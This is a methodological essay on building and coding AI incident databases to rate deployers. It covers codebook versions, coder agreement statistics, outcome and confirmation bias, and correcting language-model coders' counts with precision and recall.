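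A category should occur with some frequency, unless its purpose is to show that something is absent. Environmental damage is too rare to be a category in most deployer ratings. When MIT's tracker had ten harm types, MIT AI Risk Repository reported that only one incident had scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. Rare cases can go under "other", and if many similar ones accumulate there, they may need their own category in the next version.

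Coders also need a notes file that records how the team decided odd cases, so that later coders treat similar cases the same way. Hoffmann and Frase mention a Scottish football club whose automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. It is debatable whether the referee or the fans suffered harm. Coders can also flag debatable records in the data. Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 records in which the agent's causal role was in doubt, then tested how much their results changed without those records.

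The form should consist mostly of checkboxes, with short instructions beside them and longer ones in a manual. Hall warns against expanding the instructions whenever a coder asks for more detail. The instructions should ideally be tested again after every rewrite, and some ambiguity will always remain.

### When the codebook changes

A new version of the codebook can make a deployer look better or worse even if the deployer's conduct has not changed. CSET's first version had fields for overall severity and psychological harm, and CSET recorded psychological harm in 18 of the 100 incidents it coded with that version. The second version, as CSET applied it to AIID, had neither field. If someone joined the two datasets, psychological harm would seem to disappear in the incidents coded with the second version.

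The MIT tracker has changed in the opposite direction. It now has 13 harm types, having added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse to the original ten. An incident in which a chatbot deepened a user's delusions might have scored "negligible" on every harm type in the old version and "severe" on one in the new version. Because software codes the tracker's incidents, MIT can apply the new scale to old incidents too, and its site has scores on all 13 types for the whole of AIID. But an analyst who compares an export saved in 2025 with a current one would wrongly conclude that chatbot companies had become more harmful.

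To prevent this, each coded value should be stored with the version number of the codebook used to assign it. Categories also need unique identifiers, which the AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) lists among its criteria for new taxonomies. An identifier should keep its meaning across versions, so if "financial loss" later excludes lost wages, the category should get a new identifier even if its name stays the same. Splitting a category in two is fairly safe, because analysts can add the two new counts together to continue the old series. Moving the boundary between two categories is riskier, so the team should recode the older incidents. If there are too many, it can recode a random sample under both versions to estimate how much of any trend comes from the change.

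### A minimum set of fields, applied to one crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Hoffmann and Frase, the system had trouble classifying people crossing outside a crosswalk as pedestrians, so it recognised her late. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did. The table lists the minimum fields for rating a deployer, using this crash as the example.

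| Field | Type | Coding rule | Uber crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident and record numbers | Identifiers | Link every source record to its incident | AIID incident 4 and its reports |
| Codebook version | Number | Store it with every coded value | 1.0 |
| Start and end of harm | Dates | If the start is unknown, enter the listing date and flag it | 18 March 2018 for both |
| Deployer | Organisation, unnamed, unknown or private use | Link to the owner on the date of the incident; a person checks each entry | Uber |
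| Provider and upstream provider | As for deployer | Fill in even if the provider is also the deployer | Uber; no upstream provider reported |
| Evidence status | Alleged, admitted or established | Code the harm, the AI's role and the deployer separately, with dates and sources | Established for all three (NTSB, 2019) |
| Outcome | Harm, near miss or other hazard | Enter "harm" if a source reports or alleges that it occurred | Harm |
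| Harm types | Reported or not reported, for each type | Mark every type that applies | Physical harm reported |
| Severity | Ordered levels, with a separate scale for each type | Code reported types only, using the worst harm to any victim | Physical: death |
| People harmed | Number, range or unknown | Count people, not complaints or articles | 1 |
| Task, sector and affected people | Fixed lists | Use the same categories as the exposure data | Driving on public roads; transport; pedestrian |
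| Setting | Ordinary use, deployer's test or outside test | Enter "outside test" if researchers were probing someone else's system | Deployer's test |
| Misuse | Yes, no or unknown | Enter "yes" if someone used the system to cause harm | No |
| Human control | None, able to intervene, approved the action, or unknown | Code what happened and ignore marketing | Able to intervene |
| Contributing factors | Known, potential or unknown, for each of system, staff, organisation and outside circumstances | Quote the source for every factor | Known for all four |
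| First source | Press, court, authority, researcher, victim or deployer | Code the earliest linked document | Press |
| Notes | Free text | Explain any doubtful choice | Test car with a safety driver |

The setting field has to distinguish a deployer's own tests from outside researchers' tests, which should not count against the deployer. This incident happened during Uber's own test on a public road and killed someone, so it belongs in Uber's harm rate. The exposure figure then has to include the miles that Uber's test cars drove.

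Recording contributing factors preserves information that a single choice of cause would lose. MIT's causal taxonomy has one field for the main cause, with the options AI, human and other. For the Uber crash, a coder could defend either AI or human, but neither would show that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. That finding reflects most directly on Uber as a deployer, and it is known only because a public agency investigated. A coder working in the week of the crash would have had to enter "unknown" for the organisation's part in it. Most AI incidents are never investigated in this way.

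## Testing human coders for agreement and bias

Two careful people can read the same reports on the Uber crash and record different causes. If coders often disagree, a deployer's rating depends partly on who coded its records. The usual test is to have two people code the same records independently and compare their answers, one field at a time. Good agreement doesn't prove that the answers are right, though, because two coders with the same prejudice about a company will agree with each other.

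### Measuring agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the percentage of records on which the coders agree. But two people who answered at random would also agree on some records, and on most of them if nearly every answer is "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 incidents involving customer service chatbots. They record whether each one caused physical injury, which is rare, and financial loss, which is common:

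| | Physical injury | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 2 | 46 |
| Both coders say no | 90 | 46 |
| Only the first says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 88.72% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

For physical injury, each coder says yes 6 times in 100. If they had assigned those answers at random, both would say yes in 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of incidents and no in 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36%, so they would agree by chance on 88.72%. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29. For financial loss, each coder says yes half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.84.

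The low kappa for injuries reflects a real problem. When one coder reports an injury, the other agrees in only 2 cases out of 6, compared with 46 out of 50 for financial loss. Both coders would publish a total of six injuries, but the four that each reports alone may involve different deployers.

Long checklists make percentage agreement even more misleading. Hall imagines coders who check each court decision for a hundred factors, of which only a dozen or so are present. If two coders each tick 12 boxes and only 6 of the ticks match, they still agree on 88 of the 100 boxes. Kappa should therefore be calculated separately for each harm type.

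Kappa also doesn't always reveal a difference in how strict the coders are. Suppose all eight disagreements about injury went the same way, so that the first coder said yes 10 times and the second only twice. Observed agreement would still be 92%, and kappa would rise slightly, to 0.31. But if the first coder handled all of deployer A's records and the second all of deployer B's, A could look five times as harmful only because its coder was less strict. To prevent this, the builder should assign each deployer's records to coders at random, and publish both kappa and how often each coder says yes.

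### Krippendorff's alpha and the disputed cut-offs

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

> alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

With two coders and a yes-or-no field, alpha is almost identical to kappa. For the chatbot incidents it is again 0.29 and 0.84. But alpha also works with three or more coders, with records that some coders skipped, and with ordered scales. Basic kappa treats every mismatch alike, so on a five-level severity scale a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Alpha can weight mismatches by size. The version for evenly spaced levels squares the difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5.

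Treating "unknown" as a missing value can hide disagreement between coders. If one coder names a bank as the deployer and the other enters "unknown", alpha leaves the record out. In the deployer field, "unknown" should count as an answer like any other. On a severity scale, "unknown" has no place in the order, so it is better to first test agreement on whether the severity is known, and then calculate alpha for the levels.

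Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, suggested that a value above 0.8 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.8 only tentative ones. According to Hall, some methodologists find this too strict because a few disagreements can lower alpha sharply when one answer is much more common than the others. On a more lenient scale for kappa, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". A value of 0.65 is "substantial" on the kappa scale but too low even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard, so a database should publish the numbers as well as any labels.

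As the critics say, a field can have a low kappa even when few of its entries are wrong. But those few errors can still matter in this rating, because the rare entries are the deaths and serious injuries. A sensible rule would be to require a kappa of at least 0.8 for fields that enter the rating's formula, such as the deployer and whether harm occurred. For a field between 0.67 and 0.8, the builder can calculate the rating twice, once from each coder's answers, and keep the field only if the ranking of deployers barely changes. The builder should set these rules before seeing the results.

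If a field fails, Hall's options are to retrain the coders, rewrite the categories, drop the field, or use it with caveats. Merging detailed categories into a broader one is often the easiest fix.

### How many records to code twice

Researchers often double-code about a tenth of their records. But the precision of kappa depends on the number of double-coded records and on how common each answer is, and hardly at all on the share of the database. A rough standard error is:

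> √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) ÷ number of records) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the 100 chatbot incidents, this gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.73 to 0.95 for financial loss. For physical injury, the interval runs from below zero to about 0.76, so the coders' agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to quite good. To estimate kappa to within 0.1, the team would have to double-code about 110 incidents for financial loss and about 2,200 for physical injury.

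Double-coding 2,200 incidents to test one field is impractical for most projects. A random sample of 150 to 200 is enough for the common fields. For rare harms, a second coder can code every incident in which the first coder reported the harm, plus a random sample of the others, without seeing the first coder's answers. The team should publish those results separately, because kappa tends to be higher in a sample where the harm is more common. The sample should also include every rated deployer, since coders may agree less about companies that the press hardly mentions than about those it covers in detail.

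Double coding should include the fields that look easy, because Hall warns that even trained coders make a surprising number of mistakes on items as simple as dates. A researcher working alone should recruit a colleague with similar expertise to code at least part of the material independently.

### Coders agree more about harm than about cause

Malpractice research gives an idea of how much agreement is realistic. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) investigated how many malpractice claims lacked merit, using a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five US insurers. The claims covered surgery, obstetrics, medication, and missed or delayed diagnosis. The reviewers were doctors from the relevant specialties, some still in the last stage of their training. They attended a one-day course, had a detailed manual,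 and spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file.

The reviewers first recorded any injury and its severity, and stopped if they found none. Otherwise they considered 17 human factors that might have contributed, then judged whether a medical error had caused the injury. They rated this on a six-point scale, from little or no evidence of error to virtual certainty, and the study counted 4 or more as an error. 3% of the claims involved no injury, and 37% involved an injury without an error. The insurers had paid 73% of the claims with errors and 28% of those without.

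For 148 files, a second reviewer repeated the work without knowing the first reviewer's answers. The kappas were:

| Judgement | All double reviews | Without close calls |
|---|---|---|
| Was there an injury? | 0.78 | not applicable |
| Did an error cause it? | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| – surgery | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| – medication | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| – obstetrics | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| – missed or delayed diagnosis | 0.42 | 0.63 |

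The low figure for diagnosis is understandable, because a reviewer has to decide what a doctor should have suspected at the time while already knowing what the illness turned out to be. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains that people who know the final diagnosis overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. Coders will probably have the same difficulty with AI systems that miss something, such as a fraud filter that lets a scam through or a chatbot that overlooks signs of suicidal intent.

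The right-hand column leaves out the claims that the first reviewer scored 3 or 4, the two middle points of the scale. These close calls were about a quarter of all claims. Without them, kappa for error rose from 0.63 to 0.80, while the share of claims without an error rose only from 37% to 40% and the study's main findings held. This comparison was possible because the reviewers had recorded their confidence, which takes a coder a few seconds. An AI codebook should ask coders for their confidence wherever they judge a cause. But a rating that dropped the close calls might favour deployers that release little information, because their incidents are harder to interpret. It is safer to calculate the rating both with and without the close calls.

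Even 148 double reviews leave a lot of uncertainty about how well reviewers agree. The 95% confidence interval is 0.65 to 0.90 for injury and 0.12 to 0.74 for error. Each of the four types of claim had only about 37 of those reviews on average, so the differences between types are even less certain.

Public reports of AI incidents contain far less information than an insurer's file, but coders working from them have reached similar agreement. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. After a pilot, two team members coded the incidents independently and then settled their differences. The team measured agreement before any discussion, on a random sample of 150 incidents. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the *failure mode*, the mechanism most directly implicated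 in the harm. Kappa was 0.58 for whether to flag a case as one in which serious harm was plausible but could not be confirmed from the reports. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat every finding about failure modes as provisional.

One of their examples shows why causes are hard to code. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The team attributed the incident to the system's poor reliability. It also noted that nobody had to confirm the alert before the armed response, and another coder could reasonably have called that the main failure. The codebook allowed only one primary failure mode per incident, so the coders couldn't record both as primary.

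Coders found it especially hard to distinguish violations of a setting's norms, such as a chatbot discussing adult topics with 13-year-olds, from failures to comply with regulations. Those two categories contain 625 of the 1,331 incidents, so the confusion could seriously distort the count for either one. But both belong to a larger group of failures in how organisations deploy and govern AI, so confusing them doesn't change that group's total of 779 incidents, compared with 196 for technical failures. The merging that Hall suggests would work well here.

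In both studies, coders agreed more about harm than about its cause. Neither gap is conclusive, because the confidence intervals in the malpractice study overlap and the gap in the child-incident study is only 0.06. Still, there is good reason to expect the pattern, because coders can usually read in a source that someone was hurt, but to decide on a cause they must judge what would have happened if the system or the staff had behaved differently. A deployer rating should therefore count harms and use causes mainly to help readers understand the count. It also needs reliable deployer names. Jiao and colleagues did not code these, and they were among the weaker fields in the DISC dataset.

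### Coders who share an expectation

Each file in the malpractice study showed whether the insurer had paid. Studdert and colleagues could not remove this information, so they told reviewers to ignore it. They concede that it may still have led reviewers to find errors in paid claims and miss them in unpaid ones. Comparing the double reviews cannot detect this bias, because both reviewers of a file knew whether the insurer had paid. If that knowledge influenced them both, it probably raised kappa.

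Something similar seems to have happened in the Supreme Court Database, which labels rulings as liberal or conservative. The label depends on which legal issue the coder first decides the case concerns. Good Authority, a political science site, gives the example of a 1969 case about a joint operating agreement between two newspapers. A ruling for the newspapers is liberal if the coder classifies the case as a free speech case, but conservative if the coder classifies it as an antitrust case. A coder who expects liberal rulings from a liberal court can therefore confirm that expectation by choosing the issue, while still following the rule for the final label exactly.

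Harvey and Woodruff (2013), in *Confirmation Bias in the United States Supreme Court Judicial Database*, tested for confirmation bias in a sample of broadly comparable cases. They found that the issue codes depended on who had won and on the Court's known preferences, in the direction that confirmation bias predicts. Compared with more objective measures of the rulings, the database's labels overstated the influence of the justices' own preferences and understated that of Congress. An earlier draft of the paper argued that this may have led many researchers to conclude, wrongly, that Congress does not constrain the Court. The coding process could easily have allowed such a bias. According to the Supreme Court Database's documentation, its coder entered most cases since the 1950s within days of the ruling, and so would almost certainly have known who sat on the Court and who had won.

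If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice after a long series of leading questions, one coder may record misuse by the user and another a failure of the deployer's safeguards. Suppose the rating excludes misuse, and two companies each have 30 clear failures and 10 ambiguous incidents. Coders who distrust the first company might count 8 of its ambiguous incidents as failures but only 2 of the second company's. With totals of 38 and 32, the first company would look 19% worse because of its reputation. Coders who shared that distrust would agree almost perfectly, so their agreement would not reveal the bias.

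Lee Epstein, Christopher Parker and Jeffrey Segal used the Supreme Court Database to study 516 free speech cases and found that justices favour speakers from their own ideological side. Two of them independently coded the speakers in the most recent cases as liberal or conservative, and reported "almost no disagreement". One of the two then coded the rest alone. In *Free Expression, In-Group Bias, and the Court's Conservatives*, Pettys objected that many of the codes were wrong or debatable, and that the database itself might have caused some of the problems. He cites the law professor Carolyn Shapiro, who recoded 95 cases from the database and found that 35 had both liberal and conservative elements but only a single label.

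In *A Response to a Critique of Our Study on In-Group Bias*, Epstein, Parker and Segal (2014) counted 36 challenges among the roughly 400 coding decisions that Pettys had examined. They rejected 29 of these as differences of opinion about the coding rules. For example, they code a challenge to an election law by whether it would include more people in politics, whichever party brings it. They corrected seven cases, which hardly changed their overall results.

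That answers the criticism of their general conclusion, but the results for individual justices were less stable. After the corrections, Chief Justice Roberts's support for liberal speakers fell from 15.4% to 7.7%. He had cast only 27 votes in the study, and the published percentages imply that his votes for liberal speakers fell from two out of 13 to one. Similarly, a few coding errors may barely affect the average for an industry but halve or double the score of a deployer with a dozen incidents.

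The dispute also shows that "almost no disagreement" can mean little when the two coders designed the study together, because they may share an understanding of the rules that isn't in the codebook. Pettys suggests giving a detailed written protocol to disinterested people and letting them do the coding. For a deployer rating, that means coders who did not design the rating, have no stake in a rated company, and know the rules only from the codebook and the training.

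### How the outcome affects judgements of fault

A severe injury can make the same conduct look worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to assess 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that changed only the outcome, from temporary to permanent injury or the reverse. The reviewers did not know the purpose of the study. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers made a temporary injury permanent, and rose by 28 points when they made a permanent injury temporary. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

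Caplan and colleagues compared bad outcomes with less bad ones. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, added a group of doctors who did not learn the outcome at all. They gave 191 Dutch doctors four case descriptions, chosen to range from excellent to poor care. In three of the cases, the share of doctors who considered the care adequate depended heavily on the ending:

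| Case and intended quality of care | Bad outcome | Outcome withheld | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma, below-average care | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain, poor care | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal pain case, the bad outcome made doctors condemn care that most of them would otherwise have accepted. In the chest pain case, the good outcome made some doctors excuse care that nearly all the others rejected. Withholding the outcome avoids both errors. The outcome had no effect in the fourth case, in which a patient with a headache received excellent care.

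Telling coders to disregard the outcome is unlikely to be enough. When Baron and Hershey (1988) had people judge the quality of medical decisions and gambles, outcomes influenced their judgements, even though those who were asked said that outcomes should not. Experience may not help much either, since doctors' years of practice made no difference in the Dutch study.

Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, found a smaller effect that depended on the question. Their 212 participants read about hospital incidents and the findings of an investigation. On a five-point scale, the average rating of the staff's responsibility rose from 2.99 when the patient suffered little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. Patient safety experts showed the same tendency, but less strongly. Ratings of how avoidable the incident was stayed at about 4 whatever the outcome. Those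 ratings had limited room to rise, so this is only weak evidence that asking about avoidability protects against bias, but it is a reason to ask coders whether a particular safeguard was missing rather than how much the deployer was to blame.

Outcome bias would penalise deployers in dangerous fields twice in a rating. A hospital's AI errors are more likely to kill people than a shoe shop's, and the severity field should show that. But if the deaths also lead coders to find more negligence at the hospital than they would for the same conduct at the shop, the cause fields will count severity again.

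### Facts that the source selected

A text can also be biased before a coder reads it. Hall warns people who code court decisions that judges select the facts that support their ruling. They may leave out facts they don't need to explain the ruling, or present the rest in a way that favours it. Judges usually leave out race, for example, unless they think it might be legally relevant. White people are therefore rarely identified as white, and a coder who counted the mentions would get a false picture of who comes to court.

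News reports on AI have the same gaps. A journalist will mention the applicants' race when writing about a biased hiring tool, but probably not when writing about a tool that lost applications. This is another reason for coders to enter "unknown" when a source leaves out a detail.

The selection of facts also makes some analyses circular. According to Hall, researchers cannot safely predict rulings from the facts in an opinion, because the judge chose those facts to explain the ruling. Suppose an analyst finds that investigators blame the deployer more often when human oversight was missing. Missing oversight may make deployers culpable, or investigators may only mention missing oversight when they have already decided to blame the deployer.

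Hall suggests comparing the facts in an appeal court's opinion with those in the trial court's opinion or a dissent. A builder of an AI incident database can make a similar comparison when both sides have published an account, by having one coder read the complaint and the news stories based on it and another read the company's response or an official investigation. If two coders who read the same article agree on a field at 0.8, and two who read opposing accounts agree at 0.5, the value coded for that field depends heavily on whose account reached the database. This test will be possible for only a minority of incidents, mostly those that led to litigation or an investigation.

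### Building the checks into the coding

Much of this bias is preventable if coders don't see the deployer's name or the severity of the harm until they need to. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, likewise advises against revealing a patient's outcome to people who classify diagnostic mistakes. For AI incidents, the work could go in this order:

1. One person identifies the deployer and provider, then makes a copy of the sources with neutral labels in place of the names of companies, products and executives. This person also covers passages that show how severe the harm was.
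2. Two coders independently read the copy and code misuse, human control and contributing factors, with a confidence score for each judgement.
3. The software locks those answers and shows the coders the covered passages. They then code the types of harm, the severity and the number of people harmed.
4. The software saves both coders' answers, and only then do the coders see where they disagree.

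Studdert and colleagues used the opposite order, with severity before error, which may have strengthened any outcome bias. Coders do need to know which event they are explaining. They can be told that a hospital's software left out a drug allergy and that the patient received the drug, without being told whether the patient had a rash or died. The person who prepares the copy should only cover words, not summarise, because summarising would mean selecting facts again.

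Some incidents are so well known that coders will recognize them despite the labels. After finishing a record, each coder can guess the deployer's name. If coders give harsher answers when they guess correctly, the name is probably influencing them, though famous incidents may also be worse. This procedure takes time, so those running a large database could limit it to rated deployers and to the fields that determine whether an incident counts.

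Swapping the names is a more direct test, and works like the paired cases of Caplan and colleagues. The builder picks incidents that could have happened at either of two companies and makes two versions of each, one with each company's name. Each coder sees only one version of an incident, chosen at random and mixed in with ordinary records. If coders find a safeguard failure in 60% of the incidents under one name and 45% under the other, the difference is due to the name or to chance. The test needs about 175 codings under each name to have an 80% probability of detecting a gap of that size. A smaller test would detect only a very strong bias. The altered versions must never enter the database, because they attribute real harm to an uninvolved company.

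Coders will still disagree, and the way they settle their disagreements can introduce a new bias. Hall points out that discussion may improve the coding but does not establish that it is reliable. The group may reach consensus arbitrarily, or adopt an expert's view that nobody else could reproduce. Even a majority vote among three coders may just reflect the third coder's opinion. To test reliability, a second panel has to code a sample of the same records independently. Hall also describes the Delphi technique from medical research, in which experts rate a case alone, discuss each other's ratings, and then rate it alone again. If they still differ, the majority decides.

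However the coders settle a disagreement, the database should keep both original answers, the final answer and the reason for it. An auditor can then check how the coders settled disputes for each deployer. Suppose the coders disagreed about 20 of one company's incidents and 20 of another's, and after discussion counted 15 against the first company and 5 against the second. The incidents may have differed, but a fresh pair of coders should review all 40 with the companies' names hidden.

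## Using language models as coders and correcting their errors

Two people can code a few hundred incidents independently, but not the 19,565 entries in the OECD monitor. Language models make coding on that scale cheap. In *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge*, Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec (2026) used one to code about 440,000 US Courts of Appeals opinions in a week for about $3,000. They estimate that coding them by hand would take over 100 years of full-time work and cost $1.5 million even at the minimum wage. But a model can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. If it makes more mistakes on one deployer's records than on another's, the comparison between them will be wrong, and coding more records won't correct it.

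### Three pipelines

The MIT AI Incident Tracker sends a model two requests for each incident. For the first, the model reads the reports, summarises the incident, lists the harms by type and assigns the categories of risk and cause. For the second, it rates the severity of each harm from the structured list of harms alone. Mylius, who built the tool, separated these steps because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings. The tool also stores a short justification for every decision so that people can trace its mistakes.

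Leaving the news story out of the severity request prevents its emotive wording from directly raising the rating, but the model then can't rate a harm it failed to list earlier. In April 2025, Mylius estimated from spot checks that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points on the five-level scale for about 20% of incidents.

Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec wanted to know whether each ruling was liberal or conservative, the same label that caused so much trouble in the Supreme Court Database. When they asked a model directly, its answers were inconsistent. If an environmental group challenges a government regulation, for example, a win for either side sounds liberal. Their best-performing method asks the model for facts and leaves the judgement to a rule:

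1. The model reads the opinion and records the broad subject, the parties and the outcome.
2. In a new session, it chooses a narrower subject and the party whose interest matters under the codebook, such as the taxpayer in a tax case. It also records whether that party brought the appeal.
3. A short program works out who won. If the taxpayer appealed and the court reversed the earlier decision, the taxpayer won.
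4. The program looks up the label in the codebook, which counts a taxpayer's win in a federal tax case as conservative.

On about 23,000 opinions that people had already coded, the model matched the human label for the broad subject 90% of the time, the outcome 87%, the type of party about 85%, and the liberal or conservative label 82%. It matched only 54% of the time when it had to choose among more than 200 narrow subjects. It also did much worse on rare subjects, finding 98% of the criminal cases but 16% of the privacy cases.

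Some of the mismatches are human errors. The model matched the courts' administrative records on the outcome slightly more often than the human coders did (88.9% against 88.3%). But on the subject of appeals from government agencies, it matched them only 57% of the time, compared with 83% for the humans, because it tended to code the underlying claim, such as a labour dispute, where the records use the regulatory category. A model can therefore be as accurate as people on average and still be much worse on one kind of case. Its average accuracy would then overstate its accuracy for a deployer whose incidents are mostly of that kind.

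An AI incident database can use the same method for its most contested fields. The builder could ask the model whether the user tried to cause harm, whether the system gave a warning and whether an employee approved the output, and then apply a written rule to decide whether the incident counts as misuse. If the rule changes, the builder can apply the new one to the stored answers without running the model again. The builder should check these answers as well as the final label, because the label can be right even when an answer is wrong. In the court database, the final label was right in 82% of cases, but all four inputs to it were right in only 68%.

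The third pipeline uses several models. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a top ten of security risks in software built on language models, based mainly on a vote of experts. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares that vote with 6,639 incidents. Nearly all of them came from databases of software vulnerabilities, and 342 came from AIAAIC. Three models independently sorted each incident into one of 20 categories, and the study used the number that agreed as a measure of confidence.

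Precision, the share of labels that were right, was highest for prompt injection, at 93%. In these attacks, an attacker's text overrides a system's instructions. Precision was lowest, at 13%, for attacks on the specialised databases that many AI systems search. The models confused these database attacks with similar categories, such as the poisoning of training data, and voting can't remove an error that all the models share.

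Those precision figures rest partly on 1,200 incidents that a single reviewer coded. The reviewer labelled each one without seeing the models' votes, then saw the votes and chose a final label. The initial labels differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, but the final labels differed in only 553 cases, or 46%. So the reviewer seems to have switched to the models' answer in roughly 350 cases. Some of those switches probably corrected a human mistake, but in others the reviewer may have deferred to the models, in which case the true precision is lower than the published figures. Lambros and Wilson also published the initial labels, so anyone can use them to recalculate the precision.

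### Testing a model against people

Mylius promised a fuller validation of the MIT tracker, and a pilot appeared on 30 June 2026 in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two experts independently coded 10 incidents and then agreed on a consensus label for each item. The team compared eight models' labels with that consensus, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall. After the team clarified the model's instructions, it agreed with the consensus on all five sets of categories at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. The tracker's website now describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to agreement between two experts.

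For severity, that is a low standard, because the experts' agreement with each other was 0.31 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. The comparison also favours the models in two ways. First, the consensus labels leave out some of each expert's slips, so they are easier to agree with than a second expert's labels. Second, the team tested the clarified instructions on the same 10 incidents it had used to write them. It plans a larger study with incidents held back for testing.

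Mengesha and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, older model, judge whether incidents matched a precise question. For injuries and damage involving self-driving vehicles, the model's average kappa with the human raters was 0.69, while the humans' average with each other was 0.56. For chatbots and self-harm, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. But only three people rated the vehicle incidents and four the chatbot ones, so the human averages come from three and six pairs of raters. On the narrower question of whether the harmful event had occurred, the model did worse than the humans for vehicles (0.51 against 0.80). They call the test a sanity check, and it can't show that the model codes as well as people do.

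A test can also overstate a model's accuracy if the reviewers start from the model's answers. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model identified which work tasks were involved in 286 incidents, and its kappa with two researchers' consensus was 0.76. But the researchers were asked whether they agreed with the model's labels, which makes agreement more likely. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), one researcher coded whether people had relied too much on AI in 100 incidents, without seeing the models' labels. Kappa was only 0.53, though the question was also harder. The paper recommends more validation before anyone uses such labels to compare rates across categories, and comparing deployers is at least as demanding.

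### Correcting a count for precision and recall

If a model's error rates are known, its counts can be corrected. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are right, so multiplying the labelled count by precision gives the number of correct labels. Recall is the share of true cases that the model finds, so the same number of correct labels equals the true count multiplied by recall:

> labelled count × precision = true count × recall

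Dividing both sides by recall gives the correction:

> true count = labelled count × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a model attributes 40 incidents to deployer A and 30 to deployer B. Its precision is the same for both, but it misses more of B's incidents, perhaps because journalists often call B "a regional bank" without naming it.

| | Deployer A | Deployer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents the model labelled | 40 | 30 |
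| Precision | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Correct labels | 36 | 27 |
| Recall | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Corrected count | 40 | 45 |
| Corrected with the average recall, 0.74 | 49 | 36 |

The correction reverses the order of the two companies. A's count stays at 40 because its false labels and missed incidents cancel out, while B's rises to 45. The bottom row uses one recall figure for both companies, the 63 correct labels divided by the 85 true incidents. The total is still right, but A again looks worse than B. Users therefore can't correct a comparison if a database publishes only its overall precision and recall.

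Precision can differ between deployers even if the model reads every record equally well. Suppose a database has 1,000 records about each of two companies, and 100 of the first company's records and 20 of the second's describe real harm. The model finds 90% of the harmful records and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will flag 108 records for the first company, of which 90 are right, and about 38 for the second, of which 18 are right. Precision is 83% for the first company and 48% for the second, because fewer of the second company's records describe real harm. Correcting both counts with the pooled precision of 74%, and adjusting for the harmful records the model misses, would give 89 and 31 incidents. The second company would then appear to have about a third as many incidents as the first, when it really has a fifth as many.

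Recall is harder to measure than precision, because someone has to look for incidents among the records the model rejected. Suppose the model flags 100 records and rejects 1,000, and a reviewer checks 50 from each group. The reviewer confirms 45 of the flagged records and finds 5 missed incidents among the rejected ones. Scaled up to the full groups, that is about 90 correctly flagged incidents and 100 missed ones, so recall is about 47%. Calculating recall directly from the samples would give 45 out of 50, or 90%, because it ignores that the reviewer checked half of the flagged records but only 5% of the rejected ones.

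These estimates are also uncertain. If B's recall of 0.6 was estimated from 20 true incidents, of which the model found 12, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.39 to 0.78. B's corrected count could then be from 35 to 70, a range that includes A's 40. The correction would therefore cast doubt on the original order without establishing the reverse.

### The Bayesian version

Lambros and Wilson build this uncertainty into their correction. For each category, they start with a range of plausible values for precision and narrow it as the reviewer checks more labels. In one category, the reviewer checked only one label. If every precision from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start, finding that label wrong gives an average precision of 33% and a 90% interval from 3% to 78%, which are the figures they report. They treat recall in a similar way. They then draw 16,000 plausible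 combinations of these values and rank the categories by corrected rate each time. Leaks of sensitive information ranked from about 1st to 6th in 90% of the draws, while some other categories ranged from 6th to 20th.

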